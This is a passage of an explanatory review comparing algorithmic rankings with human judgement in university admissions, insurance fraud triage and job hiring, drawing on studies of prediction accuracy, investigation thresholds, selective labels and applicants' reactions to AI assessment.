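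Staff and the models also had different tasks. The models were built to predict completion, but nobody had asked staff to do that, and they followed criteria that each programme had set. Staff could, however, read essays and CVs that were not included in the models' data. If those documents contained much information about who would finish, staff made little use of it in their rankings, at least among the students they admitted.

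### The price of accuracy and the price of oversight

Nielsen and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen dropout. The best model that used only average grades and the programme was right 64.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the logistic regression with detailed grades and 69.6% for the transformer. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the grades in more detail rather than from the neural network.

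The extra accuracy still has some value across thousands of students. Using the logistic regression instead of the existing rankings to make the 10% cut would have kept 377 more future graduates in each year's intake across both quotas, worth an estimated $86 million in tax revenue. The transformer would have kept another 136, worth an estimated $31 million. But staff can see how a logistic regression reached its result, while explanations of a transformer's predictions can be unreliable. The researchers think the simpler model could meet European rules on transparency and human oversight, but are unsure whether the transformer could.

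The researchers' estimate of the benefit lost to human oversight is much weaker. They took a figure from research on bail, in which 18% of judges overrode an algorithm's predictions, and assumed that overrides in admissions would remove 18% of the model's benefit. The loss would be about 68 graduates and $15.6 million a year. The researchers call the estimate very uncertain. It also assumes that overrides do no good, which a college would want to test. An admissions reader who overrode the model after learning that an applicant's grades had dropped during an illness might well be right.

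If the number of places is fixed, overriding the ranking to admit one applicant pushes another out. A reviewer who sees only the first applicant's file can judge whether that person deserves a place, but would need to see both files to judge whether they deserve it more than the person who would lose it.

The transformer did better still, at 70.5%, when it was also given applicants' other programme choices and their order. But if applicants knew that their lists affected their scores, they would have a reason to list programmes they didn't want. The Danish system leaves this information out so that applicants can be honest about their preferences.

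The models and the existing rankings were about equally fair by the researchers' main measure, which compares accuracy between groups defined by sex, immigrant background and social status. One model, an older type of neural network, did somewhat better than the existing rankings. By other measures, the models' errors tended to disadvantage men and students from less privileged groups.

### Why "best" is harder to define for a class

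Colleges don't agree on what a successful student is. Koenig (2020), in *As Colleges Move Away From the SAT, Will Admissions Algorithms Step In?*, explains that the SAT suits a college that cares about first-year grades, while high school grades may be more useful to one that cares about graduation. A Boston Globe analysis found that even among more than 100 high school valedictorians, a quarter hadn't earned a bachelor's degree within six years.

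Danish universities have a financial reason to care about completion, because they receive between $21,000 and $46,000 for each bachelor's student who finishes on time. But measuring success by completion treats a student who barely passes the same as a brilliant one, and counts someone who leaves early for a good job as a failure. At the most selective American colleges nearly everyone graduates, so completion is almost no help in judging which of two strong applicants was the better choice. The Danish models' predictions also correlated with first-year grades, at about 0.4, so they captured something about academic performance, though they left most of the variation in grades unexplained.

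A college also has goals for the class as a whole. Suppose it has three places and wants at least one student from the first generation of their family to attend college. Five applicants score 95, 93, 92, 90 and 88, and only the last two are first-generation. Taking the three highest scores would miss the goal, so the college should admit the applicants with 95, 93 and 90. But if the applicant with 95 were also first-generation, the third place should go to the one with 92. Whether the applicant with 90 gets in depends on who else does, so no fixed ranking of individuals can select the right class in both cases.

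When Koenig interviewed her, Rebecca Zwick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, was developing a method for selecting a class. A college sets its requirements, such as a minimum share of first-generation students, and an algorithm finds the group with the best grades among the groups of applicants that meet them. Zwick said the algorithm often produced a class that was both academically stronger and more diverse than the one the college had actually chosen.

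The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm because it scores the classes on the goals the algorithm was given, while the real admissions officers may also have needed particular students, such as a goalkeeper or a bassoonist. But the method does divide the work sensibly. People decide the college's goals and how much of one to give up for another, and software searches far more combinations than a committee could consider.

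It also suggests that a college wanting to compose a class by hand needs a shortlist of the strongest applicants in each group it might draw from. A shortlist of only the highest scorers overall may leave out people the college needs.

### Whether reading helps with close applicants

None of these studies directly tests whether human readers choose well among applicants with nearly equal scores, but the Danish study comes closest. When Nielsen and colleagues added the human ranking to the logistic regression, the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%, an increase about the size of the margin of error.

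This result is weaker evidence against human reading than it seems. Only 38% of the students had applied through the secondary quota, so most had no human ranking to add. Even a very informative ranking could have improved the overall figure only modestly. A fairer test would measure the improvement among secondary-quota applicants alone, and separately among those with similar model scores.

In the older studies that Kuncel and colleagues collected, formulas predicted students' grades better than experts did, but those studies didn't test choices within a shortlist.

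Colleges are in a better position than most employers to test whether human readers choose better than chance among applicants with nearly equal scores, because they fill so many places at once. A college could let its readers choose 200 applicants from such a group, choose another 200 from the same group by lottery, and compare how the two sets of students did. Comparing graduation rates would take years and require fairly large numbers. If about 80% of students finish, two groups of 200 could differ by up to eight percentage points through chance alone. First-year grades would give an earlier and probably more precise answer, provided the college allowed for differences between courses.

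## Insurance fraud triage: what investigation data show

An insurer can check a suspicious claim before paying it, whereas a college may wait years to learn whether it admitted the right student. The insurer's investigators can also gather evidence that the score doesn't include, for example by visiting the scene of an accident. But insurers investigate so few claims that they know little about the rest, which makes it hard to tell how well either the software or the investigators are doing.

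### From claim to investigation

*Strategies for detecting fraudulent claims in the automobile insurance industry* (Viaene, Ayuso and colleagues, 2007) describes how a typical car or property insurer handles fraud. When a claim arrives, software may check it against rules and give it a score. The insurer pays low-scoring claims quickly. An adjuster, the employee who works out what the insurer owes, examines suspicious claims more closely, and some go on to a special investigation unit. Investigators there rely mostly on experience to decide which leads to pursue.

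Few cases reach court. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and losing one can damage an insurer's reputation. Insurers usually prefer to confront the claimant with their findings and press them to reduce or withdraw the claim.

Without software, detecting fraud depends largely on whether an adjuster happens to notice warning signs. Insurers tend to equate good service with fast payment, so adjusters have little time or incentive to look for fraud. A fraud score can direct their attention, but a high score means only that a claim resembles earlier frauds or looks unusual, and the insurer still needs evidence to refuse payment.

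### Why most flagged claims are honest

In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its model flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 800 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 14% of the 5,750 flagged claims are fraudulent. Although a flagged claim is about 14 times as likely as an average claim to be fraudulent, it is still probably honest.

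If the insurer can investigate only 1,000 of the 5,750 flagged claims, choosing them at random would uncover about 139 frauds. Suppose instead that adjusters read all the flagged files and refer half of the frauds and a tenth of the honest claims. Investigators would then receive 400 frauds and 495 honest claims, so 45% of their cases would be fraudulent.

The adjusters add a lot in this example because they can tell fraudulent from honest claims even among those the model flagged. If they relied on the same warning signs as the model, they would add much less. Even with good adjusters, the insurer pays 600 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, including 200 that the model missed and 400 that the adjusters let through.

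### Probability, money and proof

The best claim to investigate isn't always the one most likely to be fraudulent. The table shows three more hypothetical claims. The last column is the chance of fraud times the amount claimed times the chance of proving the fraud.

| Claim | Chance of fraud | Amount claimed | Chance of proof if fraudulent | Expected saving before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratched door | 60% | €500 | 80% | €240 |
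| Stolen car | 20% | €10,000 | 30% | €600 |
| Repair bill | 35% | €3,000 | 90% | €945 |

Ranking the claims by probability of fraud puts the scratched door first. Ranking them by probability times amount puts the stolen car first, but a false theft report may be hard to disprove. Once the insurer also considers the chance of proving fraud, the repair bill is the best claim to investigate. Experienced investigators may be able to judge that chance better than a model can. The scores from a model trained on proven frauds also tend to mix the chance of fraud with the chance of proof, because the model learns which frauds insurers manage to prove.

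Viaene and colleagues tested the value of knowing the claim amount on 2,403 Spanish car-damage claims from 2000. The insurer had investigated all of them and classed 174 (7.24%) as fraudulent. When the model flagged only claims with a fraud probability above 50%, it flagged none. Lowering the threshold to 7.24% caught 54% of the fraudulent claims but also flagged 34% of the honest ones. The researchers report that this rule, which ignored claim amounts, lost €71,049, while a rule that used them made a profit of €71,832.

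However, their method counts the value of each fraudulent claim twice, as a loss if the insurer pays it and as a gain if the insurer refuses it. The researchers' figures imply that, compared with paying every claim, the rule without the amounts saves about €36,500 and the rule with them about €93,800. Nearly all of the improvement came from using the amount to predict fraud, since fraudulent claims averaged €1,207 and honest ones €788. Adjusting the threshold to the money at stake as well added only about €2,500.

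Using the amount therefore still looks worthwhile, though the researchers tested their models on the same claims they had used to build them, which makes the results look better than they should. Investigations cost an average of €232 for fraudulent claims and €60 for honest ones, which suggests that proving fraud takes more work than clearing an honest claim.

### How far down the list to go

In *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) work out how many claims an insurer should investigate. Suppose an investigation costs c and always reveals the truth, and refusing a fraudulent claim saves its value, t. An insurer that considers only the claim in front of it should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds c/t. At the large European car insurer in the study, an investigation cost €280 and the average claim was €1,284, so the threshold was about 22%.

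Whether a claim reaches the threshold depends on its warning signs and on how common fraud is. Let p be the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Let f be the share of fraudulent claims that show a certain combination of warning signs, and n the share of honest claims that show it. For a claim with those signs,

probability of fraud = f·p / [f·p + n·(1 − p)]

The insurer's estimated fraud rate was 8%. At that rate, a combination of signs has to be about 3.2 times as common among fraudulent claims as among honest ones to justify an investigation. At a fraud rate of 1%, it would have to be about 28 times as common.

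Dionne and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, an insurer should investigate some claims below the threshold. Each of these investigations loses money on average, but the prospect of being checked deters some people from cheating. An investigation unit that had to make a profit would drop these cases, so the researchers argue that insurers shouldn't run the unit as a profit centre. They also recommend paying investigators a larger bonus for catching fraud where success is less likely, because a flat bonus would lead them to focus on the types of policyholder among whom fraud is easiest to find.

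The researchers estimated what the best policy would achieve using 857 claims that the insurer's staff had referred for investigation and about 1,000 drawn at random from those staff considered honest. They identified 13 useful warning signs. Under the best policy, the insurer would investigate 9.23% of claims and catch 67% of frauds, and 57.8% of investigations would find fraud. On 500,000 claims, the policy would save the insurer about €21 million, or 41% of what fraud was costing.

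These results come from a model, and the researchers counted suspected fraud as fraud. They also left deterrence out of the main estimate, so the true saving could be larger. The 57.8% success rate depends heavily on the assumed fraud rate. If only 1% of claims were fraudulent, the same policy would succeed about 14% of the time, much like the flags in the invented example.

Of the 857 claims that staff had referred, 673 (79%) contained established or suspected fraud. That is higher than the best policy's 57.8%, but a high success rate doesn't prove good human judgement, because staff can raise it by referring only the most blatant cases and letting the others through.

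### Suspicion, admission and proof

An insurer's fraud rate depends on what it counts as fraud. *A Comparison of State-of-the-Art Classification Techniques* (Viaene, Derrig and colleagues, 2002) used 1,399 injury claims from car accidents in Massachusetts in 1993. A senior claims manager had reviewed each file and rated how suspicious it was on a ten-point scale, with 0 for no suspicion. About 43% of the claims scored at least 1, 28% at least 4 and 9% at least 7. Yet Massachusetts insurers refused only about 1% of injury claims, which would be about 14 of the 1,399.

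The researchers tested how well several kinds of model reproduced the manager's judgements. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, performed about as well as much more complex methods. An insurer could therefore copy its expert's suspicions with a simple model, but the comparison doesn't show whether those suspicions were right, and another expert might not share them.

The Spanish insurer used a stricter definition, recording fraud only when policyholders admitted deliberately misrepresenting the damage. But it obtained many admissions by telling people it would refuse the claim or cancel their contract. Guilty people usually confessed to keep their insurance. An innocent person might confess for the same reason, and the insurer would record a guilty person who didn't confess as honest.

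An insurer can avoid these labels by ranking claims on how unusual they are. *Fraud Classification Using Principal Component Analysis of RIDITs* (Brockett, Derrig and colleagues, 2002) presents a method for insurers that have no reliable sample of known frauds. The method first scores each warning sign, giving rarer signs higher values when they are present. A sign that appears in 10% of claims might count as 0.9 where it is present and −0.1 where it is absent, while one that appears in half of claims would count as 0.5 or −0.5. The method then gives the most weight to signs that tend to occur together. This works only if fraud is the main reason they occur together. Otherwise, the method may rank a group of honest but unusual claims near the top.

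### Links between claims

A claim may look legitimate on its own even though the people and businesses involved connect it to several frauds. In *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (2020), Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues built a network from a few million claims and the policyholders, brokers, garages and damage experts linked to them. Some of the researchers work for the Belgian insurer AG.

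Their method spreads suspicion outwards from known frauds. Each claim passes part of its score to the people and businesses involved, who pass part of theirs to their other claims, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. In symbols,

c = α·S·p + (1 − α)·c⁰, with p = Sᵀ·c

Here c holds the scores of the claims, and p holds the scores of the people and businesses. S records who is linked to which claim, c⁰ marks the known frauds, and the constant α sets how much the links count. S also reduces the influence of anyone with many connections, so a large garage doesn't make every customer look suspicious.

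The researchers then tested models on motor claims they had held back. When the models used only details of the claim and the policyholder, the 10% of claims with the highest scores contained about 21% of the known frauds. Adding information from the network raised this to 38%, which still left most known frauds outside the top tenth. Some of the gain may be circular, because the insurer already used links to earlier frauds as a reason to investigate and so was more likely to discover fraud in those parts of the network.

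A second set of models predicted which claims the insurer had chosen to investigate. The insurer was much more likely to investigate a claim if someone had called the police to the scene. But in the models that used only claim and policyholder details, a police visit didn't significantly predict known fraud. Investigating more of these claims should have uncovered more fraud among them, so these investigations probably found fraud less often than others did. Staff may have given police involvement too much weight, or they may have investigated these claims for other reasons.

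### Random audits

In the years Óskarsdóttir and colleagues studied, the insurer formally investigated fewer than 1% of claims and found fraud in fewer than half of those. Because such records show confirmed outcomes only for the claims the insurer chose to investigate (the "selective labels" problem), a model trained on them can repeat earlier mistakes.

Suppose two garages each handle 10,000 claims a year, and 2% of each garage's claims are fraudulent. An insurer investigates 1,000 claims from garage A and none from garage B, so it finds about 20 frauds at A and none at B. A model that treats uninvestigated claims as honest will rate A's customers as riskier. The insurer will investigate A again the next year, and the new records will appear to confirm the model.

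Training only on investigated claims causes the opposite error. Adjusters picked these claims because they looked suspicious, so the model overestimates fraud among ordinary claims. *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims* (Pinquet, Guillén and Ayuso, 2007) corrects for this with two linked equations, one for whether adjusters investigate a claim and one for whether it is fraudulent. The results were close to those from random auditing but changed somewhat with the choice of variables.

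In a random audit, the insurer investigates some claims chosen by lottery, whatever their score. If it investigates one in 50 of its unflagged claims this way, it can count each audited claim 50 times when training the next model. Garage B would then get its share of investigations, and the insurer would discover that B's customers cheat as often as A's.

Investigating unflagged claims at random is expensive. In the example with 100,000 claims, the model leaves 94,250 unflagged, of which 200 are fraudulent. Investigating 1,000 of them at random would uncover about two frauds. At €280 per investigation, the insurer would pay €280,000 and learn little from so few cases. It could use the money better by giving claims with middling scores a higher chance of selection and those with the lowest scores a small one. As long as it records each claim's chance of selection, it can still weight the results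 correctly.

A random review of files is cheaper than a full investigation and can still reveal a problem. In Dionne and colleagues' sample of 1,000 claims that the insurer considered honest, 55 contained some indication of fraud. The review couldn't prove that these claims were fraudulent, but it shows that an insurer shouldn't treat all its unflagged claims as honest.

### Ranking hospitals and home-care agencies

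Fraud against Medicare, the American government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, is often committed by hospitals or care companies rather than patients. For example, a hospital can raise its payment by recording a more serious diagnosis than the patient has. *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2025) ranked 2,207 hospitals by how suspicious their 2017 billing looked, without using any known frauds as examples.

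The researchers combined eight rankings of hospitals. Some were based on unusual combinations of diagnoses and procedures, others on how a hospital's billing compared with that of similar hospitals, and one on spending that patients' medical histories couldn't explain. They then searched thousands of Justice Department press releases for the hospitals' names. The department had named 21 of the 50 hospitals ranked most suspicious, so precision at 50 was 42%. That is nearly five times what random selection would achieve, since the department had named about one in 12 of all hospitals.

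The true figure could be higher, because the other 29 hospitals may include some that nobody has caught. But the advantage over random selection fell to 1.4 times when the researchers used only emergency-room patients, who are less likely to have chosen their hospital. This suggests that differences in the patients hospitals attract explain some of the original result. The top-ranked hospitals also treated more patients than average. A large hospital has more staff who might report it, so it may be more likely to appear in a press release even if it cheats no more than others.

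Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare Home Health Fraud*, trained a model on prosecutions of home-care agencies in the only nine of 94 judicial districts where federal strike forces had worked. They then estimated which agencies elsewhere a strike force would have prosecuted. This avoids treating an agency as honest merely because no strike force had worked in its district. They estimate that fraudulent agencies billed 3.4% of Medicare's home-care spending in 2008, about $520 million. The nine districts had 40% of the spending but 65% of the fraudulent spending, so officials had chosen them well.

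The estimate defines fraud as what a strike force would have prosecuted. Prosecutions depend partly on budgets and on the money, political credit or career benefits they bring, according to *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025). A model trained on prosecutions will learn these influences as well as the signs of fraud.

### Inside information and missing experiments

The Justice Department's press releases also suggest that inside information has started many more hospital fraud cases than data analysis has, although they don't describe every step of a case. Shekhar and colleagues found that 55% of the 449 releases about hospitals in their data contained the word "whistleblower", while 3% contained "data" and none mentioned machine learning. Whistleblowers are usually employees or other insiders, who can know things that billing records don't contain, such as an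 instruction to exaggerate diagnoses.

We know much less about what investigators add to a machine's ranking. None of the insurance studies in this section randomly showed investigators some scores and hid others, so they can't show how strongly a score sways investigators or how often investigators are right to drop a high-scoring case. Random recommendations swayed reviewers in Peng and colleagues' hiring experiment, so inaccurate scores might also sway investigators, but an investigator who can collect evidence has a better chance of noticing a mistake.

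An insurer could test how fraud scores affect investigators by mixing some randomly chosen claims into its referrals and hiding the score on half the files. If investigators kept honest claims open longer when they could see a high score, the score would be anchoring them. If they found the same frauds without seeing the score, they would need the software only to choose the files.

There is little public evidence on the systems insurers use, partly because of commercial secrecy. Shekhar and colleagues note that academic research has paid little attention to the data-driven fraud detection that Medicare and private insurers already do. *Comparison of Tree-Based Learning Methods for Fraud Detection* (2025) tests several models on real insurance claims collected between 2011 and 2015, but could not disclose where the data came from or what the models' mistakes would cost. Outsiders can't use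 such a study to judge whether a particular insurer's system is worth having.

### The cost to honest claimants

Most calculations of this kind leave out the burden an investigation places on honest claimants. The best policy in Dionne and colleagues' study would investigate about 19,500 honest claims out of every 500,000. In the Spanish data, among the rules that didn't require unrealistic knowledge of investigation costs, the one that saved the most money flagged about 840 honest claims to catch 116 frauds, or about seven for each fraud. Viaene and colleagues counted only the price of the investigation for each such mistake, and nothing for a claimant who had to wait for a car or answer questions about their honesty.

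An insurer could include this harm in the threshold. If wrongly investigating an honest claimant does harm worth h, an investigation is worthwhile when

probability of fraud > (c + h) / (t + h)

With Dionne and colleagues' costs, the threshold is 22% if h is zero, 32% if h is €200 and 56% if h is €1,000. The right value of h would depend on the claim. A two-week delay may hardly matter to someone with a scratched door, but it could cost a self-employed driver two weeks' income.

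Network scores can also disadvantage people because of facts they couldn't have known. In Óskarsdóttir and colleagues' data, one garage had handled 501 claims. The insurer had found six fraudulent, cleared four, and never investigated most of the others. An honest customer who picks that garage may get a higher fraud score because of strangers' claims. This may do little harm if the score only prompts an adjuster to read the file, but it could do much more if the insurer automatically withheld payment.

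Medicare has used data analysis to stop payments before a full investigation. Leder-Luis (2026), in *Fighting Health Care Fraud*, reports that the government suspended payments to more than 1,000 hospices in six months, saving an estimated $1.5 billion-plus a year. One warning sign was that none of a hospice's patients had died within six months, although hospices are meant for people expected to die within that time. Leder-Luis argues that lawsuits work poorly against fraud by many small firms, because the government can't easily sue enough of them and they have few assets to lose. In an earlier fraud involving ambulance rides, prosecutors pursued only about 100 of 3,000 companies.

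An official of the White House task force on fraud reported the saving, which doesn't show how many of the suspended hospices were honest. *Why Aggressive Fraud Enforcement Keeps Catching the Wrong People* (2026), a newsletter post, claims that the government suspended hospices in Los Angeles because they were in an area with a lot of fraud, without individual evidence against them. It also describes a legitimate owner who lost his business. One critical post is weak evidence of how often legitimate businesses are harmed, but a small company whose payments are suspended may fail before it can clear its name.

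Insurers could use existing records to measure some of the harm to their customers. They could compare honest claimants whose fraud scores were just high enough to be flagged with those whose scores were just too low, and check how much longer the flagged group waited for payment, how many dropped their claims and how many later switched insurers.

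## How applicants respond when they expect a machine, a human or both

Job applicants increasingly know in advance that software will assess them. This is partly because laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 require employers to tell them, as Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) note in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. Some then decide not to apply, and others describe themselves differently. Both reactions alter the pool before the ranking, and a final reviewer can't choose someone who never applied. Some employers try to reassure applicants by telling them that a human will make the final decision.

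### Deciding whether to apply

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested this reassurance with 1,191 people in Britain. Participants added numbers against the clock, then wrote a short job application about their motivation, their method and how well they thought they had done. A human employer and GPT-4o each scored the applications from 1 to 10, then saw the other's score and could revise their own. The initial and revised scores gave four ways to rank the same people in groups of four.

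Participants decided separately for each of the four whether to apply. Those who applied earned £16 if they ranked first and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out received £4. Applying therefore paid more on average for anyone whose chance of ranking first was above one in four.

| Who set the final score | Women who applied | Men who applied |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 33.4% | 33.1% |
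| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 31.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Between the first row and the last, applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men (before rounding). This difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that AI deters women more than men.

Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that involving a human does not stop machine evaluation from deterring applicants. Their evidence is good for the case where GPT-4o made the final decision, in which applications fell by 2.8 points across both sexes. When the human made the final decision, applications fell by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

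GPT-4o's involvement mostly deterred people who dislike competing. Earlier in the session, participants had chosen between a fixed payment for each correct sum and a contest that paid four times as much, but only to the best of four participants. About two thirds declined the contest. Among the women who declined, 23.4% applied when a human decided alone, 20.0% when a human decided with GPT-4o's advice, and 19.2% in each of the two arrangements where GPT-4o decided. Men who had entered the contest applied about as often under all four arrangements.

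These reactions did not match how GPT-4o scored people. Women who had declined the contest expected an average score of 5.9 from GPT-4o and received 6.2, while men who had entered it expected 6.8 and received 4.7. An employer using GPT-4o alone would therefore have lost some applicants the model would have rated highly, while overconfident men kept applying. The paper describes the competitive men's applications when humans decided as adverse selection, meaning that the weaker candidates applied. But the difference in their chances of winning was too small to distinguish from zero, so they seem to have applied with little regard to their chances.

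### What puts real applicants off

In the experiment, people gave up a guaranteed £4 to apply. A real application takes time instead, and the reward is a job. Avery and colleagues studied 3,296 real applicants for technology jobs before comparing how AI and human evaluators scored their interviews. They told the applicants that they had passed the first stage, then randomly assigned the next step. One group only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part. Only 40% of those asked to record answers on their own did so.

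Applicants who had to record answers were also told whether AI or the hiring team would judge them. Telling them AI would judge lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which may be due to chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by 6. The gap between live and recorded interviews was 28 points. The live group had only 94 people, so its completion rate is imprecise, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. Interview format therefore affected completion much more than who would judge the interview.

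A separate survey of 606 people with suitable skills suggests why. Those who imagined an invitation to a recorded interview guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for a live one. They also rated the recorded interview less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8 for the live one. Recorded interviews are cheap to run, so applicants reasonably infer that more people are still being considered.

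Strong applicants dropped out about as often as everyone else. Among the top tenth by résumé score, 92% clicked the link but only 44% completed a recording. Suppose an employer invites 300 people and shortlists 12 using a score with a validity of 0.5. At the overall rates, 255 people would remain after the link and 120 after the recording. If those who leave are a random sample, the drop from 255 to 120 lowers the average quality of the shortlist by about 0.17 standard deviations. The recordings would have to provide enough new information to make up for that. By the same calculation, losing another 3 percentage points of applicants by naming AI as the judge lowers average quality by less than 0.02 standard deviations.

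*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* found a stronger reaction to AI itself. In this field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that humans would, or told nothing about the method. The responses were consistent with people's expectations about match quality, the information AI would use and the amount of competition. These patterns were strongest among people with science and engineering backgrounds, so unfamiliarity with AI is unlikely to be the main explanation.

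The evidence on women is also mixed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) found that AI assessment narrowed the gap between men and women in completing applications for technology jobs. Its survey suggested that women expected human evaluators to be biased. In the later study of recorded interviews, women's completion rate was 5.1 points lower than men's, with no sign that the type of judge made a difference. AI may attract women who expect unfair treatment from a human and deter those who don't, but neither study settles this.

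### What job seekers say they want

Wang and colleagues ran a *conjoint experiment* in which 1,919 American job seekers each saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose one system from each pair. The systems' features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate from the choices how much each feature mattered. The features were who decided, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered an explanation, a human evaluation on request, a human review after rejection or an independent bias audit.

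Because the features varied independently, the researchers could measure the value of human authority separately from the value of accuracy.

| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| AI screens and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
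| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation on request | 12.9 points |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

These figures imply that people chose a system about 32% of the time when AI decided alone and about 60% of the time when a human decided. Having a human decide mattered to people about as much as sparing one in five qualified applicants a wrongful rejection.

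Respondents didn't want a human decider more when the system made more mistakes, as would be expected if they wanted one mainly to catch mistakes. A human decider was worth 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 points at 20% and 23.9 points at 30%. The value of a review after rejection also stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues think applicants may value such procedures partly as a sign of respect. Respondents may also have doubted the stated error rates and assumed that a person would treat their own case better.

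The second row of the table describes a shortlist made by AI, where no human reads the rejected applications. This arrangement scored only 3 points lower than one in which a human decides on every applicant, and the gap did not widen as wrongful rejections became more common. Job seekers therefore gave employers nearly as much credit for having a human choose from the shortlist as for having one decide on everyone, even though the AI would reject many applicants first.

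When a manager reviews an AI's rejections, a person also considers the applicants it turned down. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites two studies from 2026 in which adding this review improved applicants' opinion of the organisation.

### Workers and managers choosing an algorithm

In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), workers solved puzzles and earned an extra 50 pence if they were hired ahead of another worker. They chose whether a participant acting as manager or an algorithm would make that decision. The algorithm was right 67% of the time and the managers 56%, but only 47% of workers chose the algorithm.

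The researchers call this algorithm aversion, but with about 255 workers in this group, 47% is not clearly different from an even split. Weak workers also have a good reason to prefer the less accurate judge, and workers who were more confident in their performance did choose the algorithm more often. When the algorithm ignored gender, 59% chose it. Showing workers the formula made no clear difference. In Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment, hiding applicants' gender from the evaluators did not affect whether people applied. A feature that makes people prefer one judge may therefore not bring in more applicants.

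Managers were more reluctant than workers. Only 34% handed their decisions to the algorithm, although most would have earned more on average by doing so. 50% did so after learning how many of their own choices had been correct. The researchers had deliberately paired workers with similar scores, and managers did little better than chance at choosing between them, without realising it. Final reviewers who insist on choosing among close candidates may be overrating themselves in the same way.

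### When applicants can pick the interviewer

In Jabarian and Henkel's trial in the Philippines, roughly 13,400 applicants could choose between a human interviewer and an AI voice agent. Nearly 80% chose the AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so this apparent opposite of algorithm aversion concerned only who would ask the questions. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason, since applicants could book an AI interview sooner. Applicants rated the AI as significantly less natural to talk to, so they probably didn't choose it for the conversation itself.

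An employer could also treat the choice as information about the applicant. Suppose half the applicants are strong, and 90% of the strong ones choose the AI but only 70% of the weak ones do. Overall, 80% choose the AI. Of those, 56% are strong, compared with 25% of those who choose a human. An employer that knew this would trust the second group less before hearing a single answer. (These proportions are invented, and the pattern could run the other way.)

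Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi's model of this problem, which uses data from the trial. Applicants pick the interviewer they expect to impress more. If the employer ignores their choice, it hires more people, including more poor matches, so workers gain and the employer loses. If it uses their choice without their knowledge, it hires more accurately, but weaker applicants lose. When applicants know that the employer uses their choice, the employer and strong applicants still gain slightly, but weaker applicants remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

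In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening gave the best overall results. The firm did not try each policy, so these results are predictions from a model. They suggest that offering applicants a choice between a human and AI does not always help them, because someone who picked a human just because the time was convenient could look like a weaker candidate.

### Why the findings differ

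The studies put different decisions in front of people, with different amounts at stake.

| Study | What people decided | What they stood to gain | Reaction to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Which of two described systems they preferred | Nothing | 27 points less likely to choose a system if AI decided alone |
| Dargnies and colleagues | Whether a manager or an algorithm should decide | 50 pence | 47% chose the algorithm |
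| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Whether to apply | £16, or a certain £4 | About 4 points fewer applied if AI decided alone |
| Avery and colleagues | Whether to record an interview | A real job | About 3 points fewer finished if AI was the judge |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Whether AI or a human should interview them | A real job | Nearly 80% chose AI |

A side-by-side choice shows which system people prefer, but not how many would refuse to apply under the other one. Someone who slightly prefers a human decider will choose that system every time, but may still apply to an employer that uses AI. Wang and colleagues found signs of this in their own survey, where respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on a five-point scale, but the legitimacy of AI hiring at only 2.85. The large preference in the conjoint experiment is therefore compatible with the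 small drop in applications in the paid experiment and the field trial.

The one-quarter fall reported in *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* does not fit as well. The applicants in Avery and colleagues' study had already applied for a particular job and heard they had passed the first stage, so they may have been less willing to give up than people deciding whether to let AI match them with employers.

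For an employer whose software ranks applicants and whose recruiters make the final choice, the most relevant results are the 1.5-point fall in Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment and the small penalty for AI screening in the conjoint study. Both suggest that applicants mostly accept a machine's ranking if they expect a person to decide afterwards, but neither study involved real applications.

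### Presenting oneself to a machine

Applicants may present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect AI to assess them, apparently because they think AI rewards analytical traits. Goergen and colleagues found this pattern across 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with AI.

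This effect was smaller, but still present, when a human made the final decision. In another study, participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive traits by how well each described them. The researchers added up the ranks of the analytical traits, so totals could range from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom). The median was 20 for a human assessor, 18 for AI, and 19 when AI assessed people first and a human made the final decision.

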